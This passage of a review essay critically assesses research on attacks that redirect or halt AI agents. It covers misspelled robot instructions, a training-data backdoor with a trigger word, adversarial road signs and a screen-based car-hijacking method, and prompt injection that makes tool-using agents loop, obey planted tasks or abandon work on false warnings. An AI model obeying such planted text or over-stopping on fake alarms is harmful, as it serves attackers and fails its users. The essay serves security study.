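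The paper reports an average of 41.6 model queries per successful attack, including the two preliminary runs, which seems too low. In tests by Wu and colleagues, π0.5 needed about 105 steps for a LIBERO-Goal task. At five steps per query, the two runs alone would take about 42 queries, before the attacker had scored any misspellings.

### What the redirection rates rest on

Across nine models, the attack succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of the cases that passed the filter described earlier, which required that the robot could do both tasks when told to. The last column of the table counts every excluded case as a failed attack, which gives an upper limit on the success rate for all the cases Puthumanaillam and colleagues selected.

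| Model | Completes the user's task without attack | Completes the attacker's task when told to | Redirected, filtered cases | Redirected, all cases (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 64% |
| MolmoAct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 93.4% | 77% |
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 89% |
| Octo | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% | 63% |
| SmolVLA | 88.8% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 81% |
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 96.8% | 90% |
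| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 89% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 82.9% | 95.6% | 80% |
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 76% |

In the simulated houses, an altered piece of furniture brought the navigation agent to the attacker's destination in about a fifth of episodes. That rate is among the lower ones, but it is still high for steering. When the misspellings made a task fail, they nearly always redirected it too. π0.5 failed the user's task in 98.4% of the filtered cases and did the attacker's task in 97.5%. The misspellings changed an average of 3.4 characters across the nine models.

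However, the attacker searched for and scored attacks in the same simulated episode, and could try up to 128 full runs per case. The low success rate of random misspellings suggests that luck explains little of the result. But the simulated tests include no new starting positions, so they don't show whether "staove" would still make the robot move the bowl to the plate if the bowl started 3 cm further left.

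The tests on a physical arm come closer to answering this. Puthumanaillam and colleagues trained three of the models on 20 tabletop tasks with a small desktop arm and searched for misspellings on the arm itself. They then ran 15 trials for each task and instruction. Before each trial, an operator moved the objects by up to about 3 cm and turned them by up to 15 degrees. The arm performed the original tasks reliably with the normal instruction, but its success rate fell sharply with the altered one. The misspellings therefore still work after small changes in the scene. However, the search had used the same range of positions, and the team did not test the misspellings in a different scene.

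To find out how a few letters can have this effect, Puthumanaillam and colleagues traced the example through π0.5. The model splits "staove" into the pieces "st", "a", "o" and "ve". When the researchers replaced the model's internal activity for these pieces with its activity for the correctly spelled word, the arm's first movements no longer resembled those for the plate. The same replacement for "put" or "bowl" made little difference, so the misspelling acts through the destination word.

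The tracing does not explain why "staove" leads to the plate rather than nowhere. The model may fail to process the destination and fall back on another task it learned in the same scene. This explanation fits the filter, which admits only targets that the robot can already reach on command. If so, the attack may be able to switch a robot between tasks it has learned, but not make it do something new.

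### Behaviour planted during training

In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues introduced BackdoorVLA, an attack that relies on tampering with the training data rather than finding a weakness in the finished model. They altered 4% of the training demonstrations by adding an object to the scene, such as a popcorn container, and the word "\*magic\*" to the instruction. They also replaced the correct movements with a long sequence of their choice. The trained robot should behave normally until both the object and the word appear, and then carry out the planted sequence.

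The attack worked in 75.4% of simulated trials with OpenVLA, 51.6% with SpatialVLA and 48.2% with π0-FAST, averaging 58.4%. Another table in the paper lists 43.2% for π0-FAST with the same share of altered data, which would lower the average to 56.7%. On LIBERO's set of long, varied tasks, the average was only 28.1%. Using the word alone averaged 66.7%, higher than using the word and the object together.

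These rates and the higher ones for misspelled instructions measure different things. BackdoorVLA had to reproduce a fixed sequence of movements, while a misspelling only had to bring about the right final state. Li and colleagues also kept cases that were too hard for the robot, which the misspelling results exclude. If those excluded cases count as failures, the order reverses for OpenVLA, with 75% for the planted behaviour and at most 64% for the misspellings. A planted trigger also needs no new search for each situation, but the attacker needs access to the training data.

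On a physical arm, π0-FAST carried out the planted sequence, such as putting a piece of fried chicken on a plate, in 50% of trials. The model completed only 60% of its normal tasks, so some of the failures may reflect its limited ability. A simpler planted behaviour, opening the gripper to drop the held object, worked in 88% to 95% of simulated trials but in only 20% of trials on the physical arm.

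Adding noise to the images or making small random changes to the instructions did not weaken BackdoorVLA. Screening the instructions with a language model lowered the attack's success rate on OpenVLA from 75% to 55%. Adding a protective sentence before each instruction stopped the attack completely, but it also stopped the robot from completing any normal task.

### Cleaning up the instruction

Misspelled instructions are easier to defend against because the software can correct the text before the robot model receives it. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five ways of doing this with π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal. They repeated the search against each defence, so the attacker could look for misspellings that still worked.

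| Treatment of the instruction | Attack success | Normal task success retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 100% |
| Standardise unusual characters | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| Remove extra spaces | 83.7% | 99.4% |
| Remove punctuation | 58.3% | 98.6% |
| Correct the spelling | 31.8% | 96.9% |
| Replace with the closest known command | 7.4% | 94.2% |

Spelling correction turns "staove" back into "stove", but it can miss a word broken up by a symbol, such as "st@ove". The most effective defence compares the whole instruction with a list of approved commands and sends the closest match to the robot model, so the model never receives the user's own wording.

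The remaining 7.4% is puzzling. The attack accepts a misspelling only if the closest known command is the user's, and it measures closeness in the same way as the defence. The defence should therefore always restore the user's command, and the rate should be close to zero. The attack's restriction on misspellings may also make the defence look safer than it is. An attacker who ignored it could write an ambiguous instruction whose closest match on the list is the attacker's task, and the defence would then redirect the robot.

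A fixed list also removes much of the reason for giving a robot instructions in ordinary language. If the list contains "put the mug on the plate" but no command for placing things side by side, a robot asked to move the mug next to the plate will put it on the plate. Spelling correction carries a smaller risk of the same kind, since it can turn "pan" into "pen" if only "pen" is in its vocabulary. The 94.2% in the table doesn't reflect this problem, because every instruction in the benchmark has a matching command on the list. The limitation would matter little for a factory robot with 30 fixed jobs, but a great deal for a household robot that should understand any reasonable request.

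## Driving tests: when misread signs change what the car does

Spelling correction catches an error before it reaches the robot model. In a self-driving car, the network that finds traffic signs is only one part of the system that works the brakes, so other software can also compensate for errors afterwards. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured both how often the network missed altered stop signs and how often the car drove over the stop line at those same signs.

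### From the camera to the brakes

Their simulated car worked in four stages:

1. Detection: a neural network finds objects in each camera frame.
2. Tracking: the software links detections from successive frames. It starts to track an object after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row.
3. Planning: the software keeps the car in its lane and plans a stop if it is tracking a stop sign.
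4. Control: the software turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

Wang and colleagues tested five combinations of attack and detector. All the attacks used printed patterns on the sign. They put full-size signs beside a real road and filmed them along the direction of travel, from 45 m to 4 m away. They divided this distance into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign in each range.

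They then fed these rates into a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the simulator deleted the sign from the car's detections at that distance with 60% probability. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, but they caused no violations at any speed.

The 71.2% overstates the attack's effect. It is the plain average of the nine ranges, and the detector, YOLOv2, could not find an unaltered sign beyond 20 m either. YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign in 66.4% of frames, averaged the same way, so the attack added less than 5 percentage points.

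### Seven frames before the braking point

At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to stop, so it must be tracking the sign by the time it is 15 m away. One attack on a newer detector, YOLOv3, hid the sign in 53.1% of frames overall, but in only 9.6% of frames between 20 and 15 m. The car covers those 5 m in 0.37 seconds, which gives it about seven frames at an assumed 20 frames per second. If the frames are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all seven is 0.096⁷, or about one in 13 million.

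A single detection may not be enough, however. Baidu's Apollo driving software, for example, starts tracking an object after four detections in a row. The chance that seven independent frames contain no run of four detections is about 14%. Tracking could also start earlier, since the detector still found the sign in 38% of frames between 25 and 20 m.

The simulator deleted detections at random, so missing the sign in one frame did not make a miss in the next more likely. On a real road, neighbouring frames look much alike, and low sun or a dirty lens can affect all of them. If the misses came from a few drives in which the detector missed the sign in every frame, the car would miss all seven frames in 9.6% of drives, but if they always came from the same half metre of road, it would never miss all seven. The filming took place on sunny days and provides little evidence about which case is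 closer to the truth.

### An attack built around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways. The first change concerns the size of the sign in the picture. A sign of width L at distance D appears with a width of s = fL/D, where f is the focal length of the camera. At constant speed v and η frames per second, the number of frames per unit of size is

ηfL / (v · s²)

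The sign therefore appears 50 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it appears 100 pixels wide. Earlier attackers tuned their patterns on all sizes equally, while the new design weights each size by how often it actually appears.

The second change limits the tuning to distances that matter for braking, much as attacks on video game agents targeted critical moments. If the detector misses the sign when the car is already within braking distance, the miss comes too late to prevent the stop. At very long range, the detector can't find the sign even without an attack.

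The table shows the results of both changes together. The old designs caused no violations in these settings.

| Detector | Frames with the sign hidden, old / new design | Violations with the new design at 25 / 30 / 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% / 87.8% | 100% / – / – |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% / 70.4% | 40% / 100% / – |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% / 62.3% | 10% / 80% / 100% |

With both changes, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. One change alone raised it to 20%, and the other alone raised it to 28%. Reaching the 10% in the last row took a further adjustment to the pattern. The dashes mark settings that the paper leaves out because it counts only settings in which the car obeys an unaltered sign. The car apparently ran some unaltered signs at those speeds, although an earlier table in the paper reports no such violations.

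The old pattern for YOLOv2 hid the sign in 71% of frames and never caused a violation. The new pattern for YOLOv3 hid it in 70% of frames and caused violations in 40% to 100% of runs. The detectors differ, but the comparison shows that the share of frames with a hidden sign, averaged over all distances, is a poor predictor of the car's behaviour.

The first result therefore doesn't prove that cars are safe from such attacks. It also depends on the car's settings. At 35 mph with gentler braking, the old pattern for YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and in 50% with the settings of Autoware, another driving system. Some of these violations may not be due to the attack, because a gently braking car needs about 36 m to stop, and at that distance the detector often misses even an unaltered sign.

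An older attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned version did so in 82%. The paper gives no collision rate for ordinary shirts.

All these attackers knew the detector's weights, and the simulated car relied on its camera to find signs and pedestrians. Wang and colleagues suggest that checking the camera against a laser scanner could make the attacks harder.

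Tests on still photographs continue to leave out braking. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a defence that raised correct readings of an altered speed-limit sign from 6 to 12 out of 16. The camera was between 76 cm and 4.58 m from the sign, and a car at 30 mph covers the longer distance in about a third of a second.

### Cars that remember a sign

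*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition. In later tests on commercial systems, such attacks succeeded much less often overall than the original papers had suggested. One likely reason is that these systems commonly store a sign's location once they detect it, so a later failure to detect the sign does not erase the record.

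Hiding a sign is much harder when the car remembers signs it has already detected. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames, the car takes 40 independent frames as it approaches, and one detection is enough for the system to remember the sign. The attack then succeeds on only 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, of approaches.

By the same calculation, an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has an advantage. A fake sign that fools the detector in only 10% of frames would enter the car's memory on 98.5% of approaches.

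Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make such fake signs, which look like logos or graffiti to people but are detected as traffic signs. Sign recognition systems in production cars from two leading brands recognised them in 97% of tests, a figure that counts recognised signs, not stops by the cars. In a separate test of a whole driving system, the fake signs triggered unnecessary emergency stops every time, while older attacks never did.

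A small or briefly visible pattern may still fail. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red flower. The picture made the car stop much as a real sign would when it was placed on a signpost in the CARLA simulator. It never made the car stop in ten runs when it was printed on one pedestrian's T-shirt, because it was too small.

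They then split the picture between two pedestrians, who stood so that the halves lined up from the camera's viewpoint. This also failed while the pedestrians stood still. When they walked along with the slow-moving car and stayed in view, the car stopped fully in up to 50% of runs. If that figure also comes from ten runs, the true rate could be from about 19% to 81%.

A car that halts at a fake stop sign can normally drive on afterwards, so the attack delays the trip without ending it.

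### Traffic cones on driverless taxis

In 2023, activists in San Francisco forced robotaxis to stop early without altering any pixels. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, reported that a group called Safe Street Rebel disabled Waymo and Cruise taxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) mentions dozens of incidents within a few months and describes the cars as frozen until someone removes the cone. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that the cars had to wait for a technician to reset them.

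Classical WMHT (2023) reported that neither company answered questions about why the cones worked. The software may have treated an object on the bonnet as a reason not to drive, which would be a sensible safety rule. In that case, the activists exploited the rule and did not need the car to misread anything. The reports give no success rate, so it is unclear how often a cone failed to stop a car.

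### Printed commands

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which can read any text in view. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) searches for signs whose wording and colours make such a model give a command the attacker chose. It tests the signs on DriveLM, which asks a model a series of questions about the camera images and then picks an action. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the signs produced the attacker's command on 82% of new images, compared with 2% without a sign.

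They also took photographs from a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a printed sign on the blocking vehicle and 93% with a sign beside it. In one case, the model's output included a warning that driving forward could cause a collision, but the command still followed a sign that read "PROCEED ONWARD". With InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17% without a sign to 54% with one on the vehicle and 42% with one beside it.

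These success rates are per decision, so they don't measure steering. Still, one wrong command to proceed could cause harm at a crossing full of pedestrians.

Closed-loop tests don't necessarily measure steering either. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) ran two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models in a simulator while randomly corrupting their text input with odd capitals, scrambled words and wrong letters. They report that attacks on the car's path succeeded up to 72% of the time. An attack counts as successful if, over some stretch of the drive, the car strays from a reference path by more than a set margin beyond how far it strayed with clean text. This measures how much the attack disturbed the car's path but doesn't show where the car ended up.

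*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses more informative measures. It measures the share of the route that the car completes, and also counts how often the car stalls, leaves the road or departs from its route. The separate counts distinguish a car that freezes halfway from one that turns off halfway, though both complete 50% of the route. The paper calls leaving the road or the route hijacking, but a car can do either without going where the attacker wanted.

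### Steering a car to another destination

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) measured whether the victim car reached the attacker's destination. In their attack, JackZebra, the attacker drives ahead of the victim in a car with a screen on its back. The screen can show five patterns, each tuned to make the victim steer at a different angle: 18° left, 6° left, straight ahead, 6° right or 18° right. The tuning alternates between improving each pattern and finding backgrounds and sensor readings that weaken it.

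A rear camera and GPS let the attacker estimate the victim's sideways distance l from the attacker's route and the angle Δθ between its heading and that route. The system then computes a steering correction,

Δφ = −k₁ · l − k₂ · Δθ

with fixed weights k₁ and k₂, and shows the pattern closest to it. If the victim drifts left towards its own route, the screen switches to a pattern for steering right. At red lights the attacker turns the screen off, so that the victim stops normally.

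Sun and colleagues tested two driving models, SimLingo and TCP, on 39 routes each in the CARLA simulator. They counted a hijacking as successful if the victim car came within about 6 m of the attacker's destination before time ran out.

| Intersections on the route | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Total | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

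The attacker-goal success rate was 87% for both models, although only 73% and 78% of pattern changes moved the steering in the intended direction. The earlier calculation, which used a similar rate per decision, gave a 25% chance of forcing five independent decisions in a row. JackZebra does much better because the attacker can see and correct each error, whereas an altered sofa or a misspelled instruction stays the same for the whole episode. The success rate still fell with each added intersection, where the victim had another chance to return to its own route.

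Sun and colleagues do not report how often the victim would have followed a car with a blank screen. Driving models learn from ordinary traffic, where following the car ahead is often right, so the patterns may have contributed little to some of the 34 arrivals. But crashes of the simulation software caused some of the failures.

A filter that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced the number of successful hijackings of TCP from 13 to 9 on 14 short routes. In four of the five failures, TCP completed 98% or 99% of the attacker's route before drifting off it. An attacker who only needs the car to reach a particular street would count those four as successes.

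The physical test used a model car indoors, with a phone as the screen on the car in front. The software always instructed the victim car to go straight. In one room, the victim car's steering averaged 1° to the right without a pattern, 21° to the left with the left pattern and 13° to the right with the right pattern. The phone showed the patterns in a preset sequence, so the test shows that they can control a physical model car's steering, but not that they can divert a trip.

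## Experiments on language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent that searches the web and edits files reads text, much of it written by strangers. That text can include a false claim that the task is over or an entirely new task. This gives an attacker more options than a pattern on a screen, which can only push a car's steering one way or the other.

### How a software agent finishes

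A navigation agent ends its episode by choosing STOP from a fixed list. *LoopTrap* describes three ways in which software agents finish:

- The agent asks its own language model whether the task is complete. AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, works this way.
- The surrounding software ends the run when the model writes a final answer or makes no further tool calls.
- An outside check decides, such as a unit test or a person's approval.

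Most systems in production use one of the first two methods. Both depend on how the model interprets its context, which includes the user's request and everything the agent has retrieved so far. Yang and colleagues had to compute colours that raised the probability of STOP to make a navigation agent stop. An attacker targeting a software agent can instead write a false statement about the task's progress in ordinary words, without knowing the model's weights. An outside check is harder to fool, but it requires a testable result.

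Agents also misjudge their progress when no one is attacking them. *SHIELDA* (2025) describes a group of agents that produced a design and stopped, so the agents that should have built it never started. It attributes such early stops to signs of partial success. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) also defines the opposite error, in which an agent keeps working after it has given its final answer.

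### Keeping an agent at work

*LoopTrap* studies attacks that cause this opposite error. The researchers gave eight models 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that need several steps and tools. They wrote planted texts using ten strategies from four families:

- false reports about how much work remains
- appeals to biases, such as deference to authority or reluctance to waste past effort
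- changes to the apparent structure of the task, such as checks that require further checks
- praise or invented scores that encourage more work

Each combination of task and strategy was run five times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. A simulator produced the tool results, so broken web pages and similar accidents did not affect the number of steps. If an agent normally needs T steps and takes T′ under attack, the attack succeeds when T′ > αT. In the main tests α was 2, so an attack on an agent that normally takes six steps had to make it take more than twelve.

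The fixed texts multiplied the number of steps by 2.33 on average, ranging from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Three strategies shortened the runs of Kimi K2 Thinking by 6% to 11%. An automated attacker that first probed each model's weaknesses and then adapted its texts to the model and task reached an average factor of 3.57. The highest factor was 25.

The adaptive attacker succeeded on 86% of combinations of model and task, compared with 72% for the best fixed strategy for each model, but it had up to 20 rounds of three attempts. The rates for the simpler attacks are also hard to reconcile, because cycling through all ten strategies for 20 rounds succeeded on only 57% of combinations, even though the ten included the best strategy for each model.

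The attacks had less effect on tasks with checkable answers. Texts that falsely claimed authority multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics. An agent that has checked a calculation has a reason to reject a claim that its work is incomplete, but in historical research there is always another source to read, so the same claim is harder to dismiss. The researchers measured steps, not the accuracy of answers, so the results show wasted work but not how often the user's task failed.

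*OTora* (2026) explains that an attacker who wants to waste resources may try to keep the user's result correct, because wrong actions often trigger a refusal or end the run early, which limits how much is wasted.

### False warnings and abandoned tasks

There is much less evidence on attacks that force software agents to stop early. In the most informative experiment, Xiao (2026, *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*) planted false warnings in material that agents had to read. For example, a document ready for publication might contain a notice that a compliance review had put it on hold. The notice was labeled as unverified, and the official record still showed the document as approved, so the agent should have gone ahead.

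Xiao tested 51 tasks, each with and without the warning, under an ordinary prompt and under one that told the agent to stop at any sign of risk. The last two columns show the share of all tasks that the agent completed without the warning but failed with it.

| Model | Completed without warning, ordinary prompt | Completed without warning, cautious prompt | Lost to the warning, ordinary prompt | Lost to the warning, cautious prompt |
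|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 90% | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 71% | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 96% | 9.8% | 86.3% |

The cautious prompt did not measurably harm Gemini's performance on ordinary tasks, but it made the model stop at almost every false warning, a weakness that would not have shown up in a test without an attacker.

The figures for GPT-5.4 are less clear because each task ran only once per condition. Under the cautious prompt, the model failed 29% of tasks without warnings. If it failed at random at that rate, about 0.71 × 0.29 = 21% of tasks would count as lost even if the warnings had no effect. Failures probably recur on the same hard tasks, which would make this share smaller.

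In one run, DeepSeek detected that the official record contradicted the warning, but it still stopped and requested the user's confirmation. A user who is present can resolve this in a minute, but if the agent is working overnight, the report won't go out until someone reads the message.

Alarming language may influence whether an agent stops more than the facts do. In seven document tasks with a genuine legal hold, DeepSeek always stopped when the text used warning words and never stopped when the text stated the facts plainly. The difference disappeared in seven publishing tasks, so this evidence is only suggestive.

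Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, planted comments on a test website and asked browser agents to summarise it. In one attack, "task abortion", the comment is meant to convince the agent that the task is already complete or that it must stop at once. They report success rates of 90% to 100% for denial-of-service attacks, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model, but that category also includes endless loops, and they give no separate rate for early stops. The models named in these trials, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old.

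### How one planted instruction redirects a whole run

An altered sofa has to influence several separate decisions to steer a robot, and the driving attack JackZebra has to keep changing its pattern. A planted instruction may need to work only once. *Will the User Ever Know?* writes the agent's state after t steps as

Sₜ = (T, A₁, …, Aₜ, O₁, …, Oₜ)

where T is the user's task, the A's are the agent's actions and the O's are the tool results. The model chooses its next action from this whole record. If a planted instruction is in O₃, it can still influence the tenth action.

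An agent that accepts a planted instruction can plan and carry out the remaining steps for the attacker. If the instruction is to send a file to a stranger, the agent can find the file, open the mail tool and try again after an error, as it would for its user. Suppose an agent accepts a planted instruction 20% of the time and then completes each of five necessary steps 98% of the time. The attack succeeds in 0.20 × 0.98⁵, or about 18%, of runs. If the attacker had to induce each of the five steps separately, with a 20% chance of success each time, the attack would succeed in about 0.03% of runs.

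After carrying out an attacker's task, an agent may return to its user's task or end the run. *Will the User Ever Know?* examined 2,087 successful attacks. In 71% of the attacks that the agent's final message revealed, the run ended right after the attacker's task. In 68% of the attacks that the message did not reveal, the agent returned to the user's task before the run ended. If a run ends right after the attacker's task with the user's work unfinished, the attack has both steered the agent and made it stop early.

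Attackers can aim to disrupt the user's task or to preserve it. In an example from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a user wants a report sent to a supervisor. The attacker can make the agent send it only to the attacker's address, which disrupts the task, or to both the supervisor and the attacker, which preserves it.

### Scoring the user's task and the attacker's goal

Benchmarks increasingly score the two outcomes separately. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) traces this practice through InjecAgent, AgentDojo and WASP. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, also distinguishes partial progress towards the attacker's goal from completion. A larger successor, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), tested 19 models on 40 long computing tasks, such as repairing software or setting up a server, and planted 56 kinds of attack in the files and program output that the agents would read.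 The table shows its results without defences, as scored by a language model.

| Model | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, under attack | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 94.3% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 87.8% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 69.3% | 41.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 52.6% | 8.4% |
| Average of all models | 63.2% | 51.3% | 19.6% |

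The attacks did not lower GPT-5's task success, but attackers reached their goal in a quarter of its runs. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as preparation for the user's task and carried out both. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely did what the attacker wanted, but its task success fell by 22 points. Explicit refusals can't explain that drop, because they occurred in at most 1% of any model's runs. Some of Haiku's failed runs may have stopped early without an explicit refusal.

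The size of Haiku's loss is uncertain. Its success rate without an attack comes from 40 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. The attacked runs also contain a different mix of tasks, because not every attack fits every task. When test scripts checked whether the user's task was complete, Haiku's success rate fell by only about 9 points, from 52.5% to 43.3%.

In other benchmarks too, agents often complete the user's task despite an attack. *SkillHarm* (2026) hides attacks in skills, the add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. The agent still completed the user's task in 48% of successful attacks of one type and 38% of the other. In *SIR* (2026), agents that operate a computer completed 94% to 98% of 50 user tasks under attack, and most successful attacks occurred in runs where the agent also completed the user's task. There were no runs without an attack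 for comparison.

Loose scoring can greatly overstate how often attacks succeed. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rescored the same runs under two rules. The success rate was 21.7% when any use of the tool the attacker wanted counted as a success, but 1.2% when the scoring also checked what the agent did with the tool. For example, an agent that emails the right person during an attack has used the mail tool, but the attacker has gained nothing. One model's rate fell from 62.8% to zero under the stricter rule. That model had read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and ignored it every time.

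### Newer models and repeated attempts

Recent models resist planted instructions much better. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. To count as a success, an attack had to cause a harmful action and conceal it.

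Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that resistance to planted instructions had improved more than any other part of the model's safety as an agent. According to test results quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that in a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

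Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if the outcomes were independent. Against GPT 5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded in 20.0% of cases. With independent outcomes, that figure would be 38%. Apparently every attempt fails in some scenarios, while others are much easier to exploit.

Attack success also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat reported that attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the rate at the 200th attempt to 57.1%.

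These rates all measure how often attackers achieved their goal. An agent that abandoned its task at the first suspicious sentence would score zero, even though an attacker who only wanted to disrupt its work could do so with one false warning.

### Step limits, completion checks and their costs

A step limit caps how many steps attacks like those in *LoopTrap* can waste. If an agent normally needs 10 steps, a limit of 20 keeps an attack from making it take 250. But the right limit depends on the task, and Shapira and colleagues warn that strict limits interfere with open-ended work. They also suggest blocking repeated actions, but this can prevent legitimate retries, and an attacker can evade it with small variations.

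Planted text that keeps an agent busy can also cut its run short, because the agent may reach a limit before the user has a result. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a spending limit cut off many runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker's goal was achieved in only 3.2% of the model's runs, but they say this isn't evidence that the model resisted the attacks. The model completed 62.5% of user tasks without an attack and 42.5% under attack.

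Step limits don't help when an agent stops too early. Of the eleven defences that Shapira and colleagues propose, only three cover task abortion, and all three are general measures against planted text, such as training the model to ignore it. *SHIELDA* recommends explicit completion criteria for the whole task, which the agent must check before it stops. *LoopTrap* proposes a separate module for this check, which planted text can't reach, but did not test it. Such a module could make an agent resume work if it stops too soon and halt it if it works too long. It would need more computing and a clear definition of "finished", which open-ended tasks often lack. It would also miss an attack that lets the agent complete the user's task but makes it do something else as well, so a reviewer has to check the agent's other actions too.

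Telling a model in its prompt not to follow planted instructions can reduce steering. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with five models on a set of especially vulnerable tasks, the attacker's success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The success rate on the user's task rose by 42 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 17 for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model.

A completion check does not defend against false warnings, because the agent has deliberately left the task unfinished. Forcing it to continue would also override genuine warnings. Xiao therefore told agents to look for confirmation in official records or in the document itself before stopping, and labelled each text by how trustworthy its source was. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the cautious prompt to 100%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 33% to 73%.

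Much of this gain only makes up for the harm done by the cautious prompt. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini also completed every task and GPT-5.4 completed 67%. In 16 publishing tasks, both models did slightly worse with the check than with the ordinary prompt. The check also relies on records that the attacker can't change. When Xiao altered the official records as well, the agents stopped in at least 93% of the document tasks, which was the correct response to that evidence.

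Agents that continue past warnings may also reveal information they shouldn't. With the check in place, models disclosed confidential data in one to three of seven publishing tasks. Compared with the ordinary prompt, disclosures fell for two models and rose for GPT-5.4, but with only seven tasks these differences could easily be due to chance.
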